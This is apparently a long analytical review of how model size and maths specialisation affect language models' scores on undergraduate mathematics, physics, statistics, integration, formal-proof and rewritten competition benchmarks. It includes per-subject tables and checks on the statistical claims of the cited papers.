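On the undergraduate test, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 3.3 points below the general Qwen2-72B, a model ten times its size, although it had led by 6.1 points on MATH. The specialised models' maths training, which included many synthetic problems, may have prepared them better for competition questions than for the wider range of topics in university homework.

Maths specialisation added 10.1 points on the homework problems at 72B, 2.8 more than at 7B, whereas on MATH the benefit had shrunk with size. The 2.8-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so it may be chance. The general 72B model still failed nearly two thirds of the homework problems, which left plenty of room for further maths training to help.

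The other four specialised 7B models all had lower effective accuracy than the general Qwen2-7B, by between 6 and 12 points. Three of them were tuned from the same DeepSeekMath base. NuminaMath, tuned by another team, scored about the same as DeepSeek's own model after reinforcement learning, and the instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath scored more than 5 points lower than both. This difference from tuning is smaller than the 13-point gap between the best of the three and Qwen2-Math.

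Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's average accuracy by 5.3 points, close to the 4.9 points that Shao and colleagues had measured on MATH. Effective accuracy rose by 5.6 points, so the model mostly still solved the additional problems when their numbers changed.

### Size helped in physics, but specialisation hardly did

A month later, the same research group ran a similar comparison in physics. *UGPhysics* (2025) tests 31 models, most of them from the next generation, on 5,520 undergraduate problems in English and Chinese, without randomised versions. The problems require a lot of mathematics, so they are a good test of whether size and maths training also help beyond maths questions.

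| Models | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, general (7B, 72B) | 22.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B, 72B) | 22.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1, general (8B, 70B) | 12.5 | 27.7 |
| OpenMath2-Llama-3.1, maths (8B, 70B) | 9.1 | 21.3 |

In all four rows, the larger model scored 12 to 17 points higher than the smaller one, much as in the homework test. Maths specialisation raised Qwen2.5's score by 0.1 points at 7B and 3.3 points at 72B. It seems to have harmed Llama-3.1, whose specialised versions scored 3 and 6 points lower than the general ones.

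Solving physics problems requires knowing the laws and when they apply, and a larger model is more likely to have picked this up from general text. The errors fit this explanation. When annotators examined 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers, they mostly found flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and wrongly applied laws. Calculation errors made up a smaller share than in mathematics.

The physics results are another reason to read Mistral's curve cautiously. Here the researchers replaced the old 7B model with Ministral-8B, from October 2024, which scored 13.7%, only 1.1 points below the 12B model's 14.8%. On the homework problems, the same 12B model had scored 11 points higher than the old 7B. The subjects differ, but that larger gap was probably due more to the 7B model's age than to its size. The largest Mistral model still did much better than the others in physics, with 39.3%.

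### Closed models and students

On the homework problems, o1-mini had the highest effective accuracy, at 56.3%, and GPT-4o came second with 49.9%. (The first model appears as o1-mini in the results but as o1-preview in an appendix.) The best open-weight models were Qwen2-Math-72B at 45.9% and Mistral's 123B model at 45.0%. The difference between these two is within sampling error, so the specialised Qwen model did about as well as Mistral's general model with a little over half as many parameters.

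| Model | Type | Average accuracy (%) | Effective accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | closed | 68.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 60.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | open-weight, maths | 57.0 | 45.9 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | open-weight, general | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | open-weight, general | 47.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | open-weight, maths | 43.7 | 32.5 |

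Maths specialisation cut Qwen2-72B's gap to GPT-4o from 14 points to 4, but the 7B Qwen2-Math still scored well below GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues note that o1-mini's lead grew as the problems got harder, and that the strongest open-weight models kept up with GPT-4o on easier problems but not on harder ones. More than 70% of the problems are at the second or third of six difficulty levels, so the hardest ones have little effect on the overall scores.

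The homework system also recorded students' answers to 100 randomly chosen problems, each completed by 99 to 1,537 students, and an average of 56.5% of first attempts were correct. The closest measure for models is average accuracy, because each student sees only one version of a problem. By that measure, the two best open-weight models did about as well as students did on their first attempts, and o1-mini did better. The comparison is rough because the models' scores cover the whole test and the students were taking the relevant courses.

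Students could try again, and 96.1% of their final attempts were correct. Repeated attempts barely helped the models. Xu and colleagues gave 20 of them their own earlier answers as hints, for up to five rounds. GPT-4o's effective accuracy rose by 0.5 points and Mathstral's by 1.3, while NuminaMath's fell by 2.2. The models weren't told whether their earlier answers were right, so the hints could reinforce a mistake as easily as correct it.

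### The 2,048-token limit

None of the open-weight models in the homework test was a reasoning model. A chat model's solution to a homework problem usually fits within 2,048 tokens, so that limit probably had little effect on comparisons within model families.

The limit may have hurt o1-mini's performance. Xu and colleagues found that the model tended to shorten its answers, which sometimes made them less accurate. One problem required solving five equations for the numbers of five types of box. o1-mini set up the equations but skipped the steps of solving them, and gave 1.5 boxes of the first type and 8.5 of the second instead of 4 and 6. It is unclear whether the limit caused this, because o1-mini may have learned in training to write short answers, and most of its working is hidden.

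A short limit is a more serious problem for an open-weight reasoning model, because its working and its answer count towards the same limit. A model that reaches the limit while still working gives no final answer and scores zero, even if every step so far is right.

*UGPhysics* doubled the limit to 4,096 tokens and included several reasoning models. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 24.6%, only 2 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the conventional maths-specialised model from the same base. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same reasoning model led by 11 points on MATH-500 (94.1% to 82.9%) and by 37 points on the 2024 AIME (52.3% to 15.7%).

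The difference in subject could explain some of this, since long reasoning can't supply a physical law that the model never learned. Size seems to matter too. At 8B, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model scored only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary Llama-3.1, while at 70B it scored 40.2%, 9 points higher than Llama-3.3. A larger model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer, in which case a short token limit would exaggerate the benefit of size among reasoning models. Testing this would require counting how many answers at each size reached the limit.

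## Calculus, statistics, algebra: where size and specialisation pay

Overall scores on undergraduate mathematics don't show the large differences between subjects. On the Hong Kong homework problems, the specialised Qwen2-Math-7B scores slightly higher than the general Qwen2-72B in single-variable calculus, but only a little over half as high in statistics. Xu and colleagues published separate results for all 16 subjects, which show where a larger model helps most and where a specialised one does. The scores below are effective accuracy, the share of problems for which a model solves all three versions.

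| Subject | Problems | Llama-3 8B (%) | Llama-3 70B (%) | Qwen2 7B (%) | Qwen2 72B (%) | Qwen2-Math 7B (%) | Qwen2-Math 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-variable calculus | 982 | 7.0 | 22.8 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Multivariable calculus | 654 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 39.5 |
| Algebra | 583 | 18.4 | 40.5 | 41.9 | 54.7 | 47.9 | 58.8 |
| Linear algebra | 498 | 6.4 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 38.2 | 32.7 | 47.6 |
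| Statistics | 401 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 31.4 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Financial mathematics | 346 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Probability | 336 | 9.2 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 44.1 |
| Arithmetic | 322 | 33.5 | 72.4 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 87.0 |
| Differential equations | 305 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Trigonometry | 178 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| Geometry | 161 | 9.9 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 41.0 | 34.2 | 53.4 |
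| Combinatorics | 88 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 62.5 |
| Set theory and logic | 69 | 5.8 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 36.2 | 18.8 | 40.6 |
| Complex analysis | 51 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 64.7 |
| Number theory | 46 | 8.7 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 50.0 |
| Abstract algebra | 42 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 26.2 |

Some of these subjects have very few problems, so chance can produce large gaps between models. In single-variable calculus, a gap above 4.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold is about 7 points in statistics, 20 in number theory and 21 in abstract algebra. These thresholds are somewhat strict, because they are calculated as if scores were near 50% and each model had attempted different problems.

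### Size helped different subjects in different families

Going from 8B to 70B raised Llama-3's score by 39 points in arithmetic but by only 5 in differential equations. Part of this contrast comes from measuring the gain in points. The 8B model solved eight of the 305 differential equations problems and the 70B model solved 23, nearly three times as many. A fairer comparison between easy and hard subjects uses the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$. On that scale the larger model's advantage is the same in differential equations as in algebra, where it gained 22 points:

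$$\frac{0.0754/0.9246}{0.0262/0.9738} \approx 3.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.4048/0.5952}{0.1835/0.8165} \approx 3.0$$

Differential equations were hard for every model, including OpenAI's o1-mini, which solved 22.6% of the problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subject needs difficult specialist knowledge. The mix of problems also matters, since about 46% of the differential equations problems are at the top three of the six difficulty levels, compared with 11% of those in statistics. The answers are often long expressions, so the automatic marking, which Xu and colleagues admit is imperfect, may have rejected some correct ones.

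The subjects that gain most from model size differ between model families. The larger Llama-3 model scored 16 points higher than the smaller one in single-variable calculus and 6 points higher in statistics, while the larger Qwen2 model scored 6 points higher in calculus and 17 points higher in statistics. Both contrasts are more than three times their standard error.

Yi-1.5 shows a similar pattern to Qwen2. Going from 9B to 34B raised its score from 14.0% to 21.5% in statistics, from 13.7% to 23.5% in probability and from 5.8% to 21.7% in set theory and logic. In single-variable calculus it gained only 1.5 points. In multivariable calculus its score fell from 16.7% to 14.2%, but that drop is 1.2 standard errors on 654 problems, so there is no good evidence that the larger model is worse.

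One possible explanation is that the small Qwen2 and Yi-1.5 models had already learned a lot of calculus, leaving the larger models more room to improve in other subjects. Llama-3-8B had not, and solved only 7% of the single-variable problems. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's 22B model scored 26.4% in single-variable calculus, about the same as Qwen2-7B, and its 123B model still reached 45.9%. The 123B model also scored 16 points higher than the 22B model in statistics.

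### A 7B specialist against a 72B general model

Qwen2-Math-7B matches or slightly beats the general Qwen2-72B in five subjects: both kinds of calculus, trigonometry, combinatorics and abstract algebra. It scores lower in the other eleven. Someone who only needs calculus can therefore get about the same accuracy from a model with a tenth of the parameters.

The specialised model's leads are all small enough to be chance, and so are most of its deficits. The clearest exception is statistics, where it trails by 14 points (17.7% to 31.4%), or 4.6 standard errors. It trails by more in set theory and logic (18.8% to 36.2%), but that gap is only 2.3 standard errors because there are just 69 problems. Its deficits in algebra and probability are also just beyond the usual 95% threshold. Across 16 subjects, chance alone would produce about one gap of that size, so these three results are less secure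 than the one in statistics.

At 72B, maths-specialised models scored 16 points higher than general models in each kind of calculus and 15 points higher in trigonometry, but only 2.5 points higher in statistics. At 7B, the gains were 8 to 9 points in calculus and 4 in statistics. Neither gain in statistics is clearly distinguishable from zero, even though the general models had plenty of room to improve in that subject.

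The other 7B specialists were weak in statistics too. DeepSeekMath after reinforcement learning scored 20.1% in single-variable calculus and 9.2% in statistics. Mathstral scored 16.3% and 9.7%.

Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference between calculus and statistics. The following explanations are conjectures:

- Maths training sets may contain much more calculus than statistics. A focus on competition problems would not be enough to explain this, since the MATH competition set has no separate calculus section either. But worked calculus exercises are common in textbooks and on question-and-answer sites.
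- Statistics problems often describe a situation in ordinary language and leave the student to choose the method. General text may teach this better than worked equations do. The same could apply to set theory and logic.
- Hypothesis tests and confidence intervals need conventions and values from statistical tables. A model without a calculator or a table has to remember or estimate these values, and a larger model can store more of them.

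The last explanation fits the same research group's physics results, where size helped and maths specialisation mostly did not. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the statistics problems are at lower levels on average than the calculus ones.

### The strongest open-weight and closed models

Xu and colleagues write that Qwen2-Math-72B is the best open-weight model in almost all subjects, but that Mistral's general 123B model does better in algebra. The results in their tables are much closer than this suggests.

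| Subject | Qwen2-Math 72B (%) | Mistral Large 123B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-variable calculus | 49.3 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| Multivariable calculus | 39.5 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 48.3 |
| Algebra | 58.8 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Linear algebra | 47.6 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 65.9 |
| Statistics | 33.9 | 39.9 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| Financial mathematics | 16.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 28.3 |
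| Probability | 44.1 | 45.5 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| Arithmetic | 87.0 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| Differential equations | 17.4 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 22.6 |
| Trigonometry | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Geometry | 53.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| Combinatorics | 62.5 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 88.6 |
| Set theory and logic | 40.6 | 44.9 | 59.4 | 66.7 |
| Complex analysis | 64.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 64.7 |
| Number theory | 50.0 | 45.7 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
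| Abstract algebra | 26.2 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 57.1 |

On effective accuracy, the specialised model scores higher in nine subjects, lower in six and the same in trigonometry. On average accuracy, it scores higher in eleven and lower in five. None of the 16 gaps in effective accuracy exceeds two standard errors, so neither model is clearly better in any subject, as was also the case overall. Among the bigger subjects, the specialised model again trails by the most in statistics.

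Qwen2-Math-72B scores 4 points below GPT-4o overall, and this gap also comes largely from a few subjects. It trails by 11 points in probability, 15 in statistics and 19 in set theory and logic. These subjects make up 16% of the test but account for just over half of the gap. Qwen2-Math-72B is slightly ahead in multivariable calculus, geometry, combinatorics and complex analysis.

Qwen2-Math-72B and o1-mini each solved 33 of 51 complex analysis problems, but with so few problems the true gap could still be almost 20 percentage points either way. In abstract algebra, o1-mini solved 24 of 42 problems and Qwen2-Math-72B solved 11. That gap is about three standard errors, so o1-mini's lead is probably real even on this small sample. In number theory, o1-mini led by only four problems out of 46.

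o1-mini is a reasoning model, and its advantage over GPT-4o varies just as much. It is 27 points ahead in combinatorics and 14 in linear algebra, but level in statistics and slightly behind in probability.

### An earlier test by topic

An earlier multiple-choice test also suggests that reasoning models gained less in statistics than in calculus. In *LLMs Are Not Intelligent Thinkers*, Gholami Davoodi, Mousavi Davoudi and Pezeshkpour (2024) took 1,958 questions from textbooks and sorted them into 12 topics. The models they tested came from different families, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. The scores below are from their standard prompt.

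| Topic | Questions | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama-3.1 70B (%) | GPT-4 (%) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 120 | 33.9 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 89.7 |
| Calculus and analysis | 517 | 19.3 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 88.3 |
| Probability | 276 | 20.2 | 54.3 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Statistics | 109 | 28.4 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 77.9 |
| Differential equations | 157 | 18.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 78.9 |

o1-mini scored 36 points higher than GPT-4 in calculus and 15 points higher in statistics. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues suspected that o1-mini had seen less training data in statistics, operations research and information theory, but they had no access to that data.

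Statistics was the best of the 12 multiple-choice topics for Llama-3.1-70B. On the homework problems, however, the earlier Llama-3-70B's success rate in statistics was only about half its rate in single-variable calculus. The question format probably explains more of this contrast than the model version does. Without answer options, GPT-4 lost 29% of its accuracy and Mistral 7B lost 70%. On linear programming questions, GPT-4 often just picked the largest or smallest option. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues also read GPT-4's explanations for its correct answers and judged only 53% to be complete and accurate. A high score in one topic may therefore partly mean that its options were easy to narrow down.

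### Statistics with data and software

The homework test gave models no software, although people rarely do statistics without it. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave models a toolkit of 35 statistical functions. Its 404 questions with fixed answers include 198 practical ones, in which the model has to choose a function for a dataset, set its parameters and interpret the output. The study tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, so it is a useful measure of how much size helps in statistics.

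The table separates the practical questions from the other 206, whose scores are the totals minus the practical results. The last column shows results on the practical questions with CrewAI, a software framework that organises a model's work as an agent.

| Qwen2.5 model | All questions (%) | Other questions (%) | Practical questions (%) | Practical, with CrewAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 38.1 | 51.9 | 23.7 | 41.9 |
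| 32B | 51.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 | 70.7 |
| 72B | 60.6 | 64.1 | 57.1 | 76.3 |

Size still helped here. The 72B model led the 32B by 9 points overall, although the two scored the same on MATH. Almost all of that lead came from the practical questions, where it was 16 points. On the others it was 2 points, well within sampling error.

The way Zhu and colleagues built the test may understate the 72B model's advantage on the other questions. To reduce contamination, they rewrote questions that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had answered correctly. They then kept a question only if at least one of the two models failed the new version or an expert vouched for its quality. This filter probably lowered the 72B model's score more than the smaller Qwen models' scores.

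Better software made up for some of the difference in size. With CrewAI, the 32B model scored 70.7% on the practical questions, above the 72B model's 57.1% in the basic setup. The 72B model's lead over the 32B also shrank to less than 6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. The 7B model improved only to about the 32B's level without CrewAI. Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly and DeepSeek-V3 had not. They classed 74% of DeepSeek-V3's errors as statistical, such as choosing the wrong test, and the rest as technical.

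The closed models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.6% and 66.3% overall, 6 to 8 points above Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, scored 39.6%, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B. Each of the 18 statistical topics has between 11 and 30 questions, too few to compare model sizes by topic. For example, the 32B model's 25-point lead over the 72B on high-dimensional data was a difference of five questions out of 20.

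### Textbook statistics in 2026

By 2026 the best models could solve most textbook statistics problems. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects over 22,000 problems from textbooks, exams and courses, and a later revision tests 2026 models on a sample of 1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.8%, GPT-5.4 87.6% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking 87.1%. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the written solutions and could give partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with those above.

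Lu and colleagues list another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 90.7% overall, which would put it level with Gemini. That figure must be wrong, because they also report averages of 89.7% on graduate problems and 82.9% on undergraduate ones, and an overall average cannot be higher than both. Weighting the two levels as in the other models' scores gives an overall average of about 86%.

The models did much worse on 900 proof tasks from statistics papers published in 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.4 led with 61.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2%, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 29.3%, down from 75.1% on the textbook problems. The results give little support for Lu and colleagues' conclusion, based on the sharp fall among smaller models, that advanced statistical reasoning depends strongly on scale. The comparison includes no model family in which mainly the size changes. Llama-4-Maverick has 17B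 active parameters but about 400B in total, and it is also older and lacks DeepSeek's training in long reasoning.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small statistics specialist from Qwen3-4B, first on about 605,000 general maths and instruction examples and then on statistical derivations. They report that training on statistics consistently improved performance. This fits the idea that earlier maths specialists were weak in statistics because they had been trained on too little of it.

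### Definite integrals

For calculus, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGRALBENCH*, tested nine models on 317 definite integrals from a graduate-level handbook and integration contests. One problem, rated four out of five for difficulty, is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\ln\left(2x+\sqrt{1+4x^2}\right)\arccos x}{\sqrt{1+4x^2}}\,dx = -\frac{\pi}{16}\,\mathrm{Li}_2(-4) \approx 0.4653$$

where $\mathrm{Li}_2$ is the dilogarithm, a special function. Each model attempted every problem three times and had to give both a formula and a number correct to within $10^{-6}$. The table uses the numerical answers. They are the safer measure, because Tang and colleagues describe checking each formula against the model's own number, so a consistent wrong answer might pass.

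| Model | Total parameters | Right at least once in three (%) | Right all three times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 32B | 44.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (reasoning) | 235B | 50.2 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 671B | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 671B | 27.4 | 18.0 |
| o3-mini (closed, reasoning) | unpublished | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed, chat) | unpublished | 26.8 | 18.9 |

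Tang and colleagues write that larger models generally did better, but that training matters as much as size. As evidence for the role of training, they cite QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which they say outperformed larger models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. The sizes of those two models are unpublished, so the comparison doesn't support the claim about training and size. The better evidence is that QwQ-32B solved as many problems consistently as DeepSeek-R1, which has 21 times as many parameters in total.

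That result is much less surprising if size is measured by active parameters, because the three models are then similar in size. QwQ-32B is dense, so all 32B of its parameters are active, compared with 37B for DeepSeek-R1 and 22B for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Reasoning training made a clearer difference. The share of problems solved in all three attempts was 12 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters. The comparison includes no maths-specialised model and no model family with several sizes, so it can't show whether the specialist's advantage in calculus has lasted.

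### Formal proofs in analysis

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write computer-checked proofs in Lean of theorems from analysis, the theory behind calculus. Half of the 200 theorems are at undergraduate level and half come from doctoral qualifying exams. One of the easier ones states that the integral of an integrable function over a set can be made as small as one likes by making the set's measure small enough.

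This test does include specialised models in two sizes. The scores are pass@8, so one valid proof in eight attempts is enough.

| Model | Type | Undergraduate (%) | Doctoral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | specialised | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B | specialised | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | specialised | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | specialised | 5.1 | 0.0 |
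| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | general, open-weight | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | general, open-weight | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | general, open-weight | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | general, closed | 16.0 | 5.0 |

The larger specialised model did better in both families, but by only one to four theorems out of 100 at each level, which could be chance. Making DeepSeek's prover almost 100 times larger therefore had at most a small effect. The 671B prover also did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a general model of similar total size.

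Among the general models, training on Lean seems to have mattered more than size. Nemotron-3-Nano has only about 3B active parameters but scored higher than Qwen3-235B. Pu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA had tuned Nemotron on a large number of Lean proofs.

Many failed proofs cited theorems that do not exist in Lean's library or left steps unfinished. The models had to write each proof in a single attempt, and Pu and colleagues did not test agent systems that can read the checker's error messages and correct their work.

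Pu and colleagues also asked three of the open-weight models to prove the same theorems in ordinary mathematical language, and used GPT-5.5 to grade the proofs. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 gave fully correct proofs of 90 of the undergraduate theorems and 75 of the doctoral ones, in one attempt each. In Lean, its pass@8 scores were 0.4% and zero. For this model at least, the obstacle was mostly writing Lean, so a low score on the formal test is poor evidence of weakness in analysis.

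## Changed questions and leaked tests, 2025 to 2026

Most of the scores compared so far come from questions that were already on the internet when developers trained the models. A model can answer such a question correctly through mathematical ability, familiarity with how competitions word their problems, or memory of the question itself. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to separate these explanations by rewording old questions, generating new ones and checking whether models could recite the tests. Their results mostly support the advantage of larger models, but give weaker support for the advantage of maths-specialised models.

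### Competition problems retold as stories

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextMATH, a test built from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and the harder problems in MATH-500. Each problem has a story version, which keeps the mathematics but moves it into a realistic setting such as an energy system. The AIME problems also have a hidden-condition version, which replaces some of the given facts with small puzzles. For example, a problem may give the number of different pairs that a set of indicator lights forms (300) instead of the number of lights (25). OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the new versions, and three experts reviewed them.

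The table gives results for the Qwen3 family, averaged over the two AIME years. Each model answered every problem 16 times.

| Model | Original (%) | Story (%) | Hidden conditions (%) | Points lost, original to hidden | Share of original accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 12 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 88 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 27 | 12 | 29 | 71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67 | 46 | 34 | 33 | 49 |
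| Qwen3 8B | 69 | 55 | 39 | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 | 57 | 46 | 30 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 61 | 51 | 25 | 33 |

The relative loss in accuracy falls with each increase in model size. The smallest model loses the fewest points, but only because its original score was so low. From 4B upwards, the loss in points also shrinks as models get larger. On MATH-500, the 0.6B model lost 20 points on the story version and the 32B model lost 9, so the larger model lost less by both measures.

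Among the Qwen3 models, size also seems to matter more on the rewritten problems than on the originals. The 32B model leads the 4B by 8 points on the original AIME problems, 15 on the story versions and 17 on the versions with hidden conditions. This is suggestive at best, because there are only 60 problems. The gap doesn't widen in DeepSeek's distilled models, where the 32B leads the 7B by 18 points on the originals and 15 on both rewritten versions.

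To find out what goes wrong, Cao and colleagues asked models to remove the story and write down only the underlying problem, and used o1-mini to judge the results. Qwen3-0.6B got this right 43% of the time, the 8B model 74% and the 32B model 75%. Of the problems they formulated correctly, the three models solved 14%, 61% and 65% respectively. Larger models are therefore better at both formulating and solving problems, but most of the improvement comes before 8B. The measure of formulation is noisy, though. For Qwen3 models from 1.7B upwards, the judge rejected the formulations for between 15% and 21% of correctly solved problems, even though a model that had misread a problem would seldom solve it.

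Some of the losses come from the rewriting. One original problem asks how many triples of positive integers, each at most 729, have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. The answer is the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000. In the published hidden-condition version, the integers become drones' step counts, which "must remain below" a threshold that works out at 729. Read literally, that excludes 729 itself, which removes 12,313 of the 885,735 triples and changes the answer from 735 to 422.

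The paper's main example of a misreading is also doubtful. The problem gives the length and width of two rectangular platforms, and the intended solution requires length to run from front to back on one and from left to right on the other. DeepSeek-R1 used the same direction for both, which the paper counts as a mistake.

Most of the problems must be sound, since GPT-5 solved 80% of the 2024 hidden-condition problems and 67% of the 2025 ones. Flawed problems would also reduce every model's accuracy by roughly the same proportion, so they can't explain why larger models lose a smaller proportion of theirs.

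### Specialised models on the rewritten problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 11.2% on the original 2024 AIME, 6.2% on the stories and 2.5% with hidden conditions. That is a relative loss of 78%, but a drop only from about three of the 30 problems to fewer than one. The 72B version had a relative loss of 65% and ended at 6.7%. On MATH-500, which gives a steadier comparison, the 7B model fell from 72.0% to 54.0% on the stories, and the 72B model scored 60.5% on them.

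Judging the effect of specialisation from these losses requires a general model for comparison. For base models, maths pre-training seems to have helped. The maths-specialised and general Qwen2.5 7B base models scored almost the same on the original MATH-500 problems (44.8% and 43.9%), but the specialised model scored higher on the stories (36.7% against 30.4%).

The result is reversed among reasoning models. The next table compares NVIDIA's maths-specialised OpenMath-Nemotron models with general Qwen3 models of similar size, with scores again averaged over the two AIME years.

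| Model | Type | Original (%) | Story (%) | Hidden conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B | maths | 56 | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | general | 40 | 27 | 12 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron 7B | maths | 66 | 46 | 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | general | 69 | 55 | 39 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron 14B | maths | 69 | 47 | 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | general | 76 | 57 | 46 |

The smallest specialist's 16-point lead almost disappears when the problems are rewritten as stories. The 7B specialist's deficit grows from 3 points to about 9. The two families started from different base models, so specialisation may not be the only cause.

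In tests by Cao and colleagues, AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, gained about 16 points on the original AIME problems, 6 or 7 on the story versions and 9 on the versions with hidden conditions. Roughly half of the improvement therefore carried over to the rewritten problems, although Cao and colleagues conclude that further maths training after the first round of tuning does not help with them.

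The same researchers tuned Qwen3 base models on either 50,000 ordinary maths problems or 50,000 story versions. On the 2024 hidden-condition problems, the models trained on stories scored higher by 3 points at 4B, 11 at 8B and 14 at 14B. Part of the weakness therefore comes from a lack of story problems in the training data, and the larger models benefited more from adding them.

### New arithmetic questions, and a 14B model that beat a 32B one

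ContextMATH tests reading as much as mathematics. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all the reading and generated new questions that no model could have seen. They gave 53 models 14 tasks, such as adding, sorting or finding the median of lists of 8 to 64 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The operations are basic, but some questions are difficult because they ask for the product of eight such numbers, which can have more than 20 digits, and the models had no calculator.

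| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answers in the required format (%) | Average output (tokens) | Accuracy with a 1,024-token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0 | 83.9 | 3,163 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.2 | 86.5 | 3,157 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9 | 91.6 | 3,091 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.1 | 91.6 | 3,028 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.5 | 99.3 | 3,608 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.1 | 93.1 | 2,846 | 30.2 |

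The 14B model beat the 32B by 2.4 points (86.52% to 84.13%), which Srivastava and colleagues take as evidence that scaling can have negative returns. The luck of the questions can't explain the gap. Each open-weight model answered 42,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.865 \times 0.135 + 0.841 \times 0.159}{42{,}000}} \approx 0.24 \text{ points}$$

and the gap is almost ten times that. However, the paper also reports standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.8 points across three repeats. Taken at face value, these give the difference a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the gap could easily be chance. A repeat with 14,000 fresh questions should vary by only about 0.3 points, so either the published deviations measure something else or the runs differed in ways unrelated to the questions.

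Answer format could account for the 14B model's entire lead over the 32B model. The 14B model put its answer in the required box 99.3% of the time, and the 32B model 93.1%. If every badly formatted answer was marked wrong, the 32B model got 90.4% of its well-formatted answers right and the 14B model 87.2%. The marking program accepted some answers outside the box, so the true effect is probably smaller. The paper's text excludes unreadable answers from the accuracy figures, but its published procedure counts them as wrong.

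The 14B model also wrote 27% more than the 32B, which may have given it more chances to catch mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the researchers ran it differently, since its output differed from that of the other five sizes in both length and format. No direct evidence supports the paper's suggestion that larger models accumulate competing rules of thumb.

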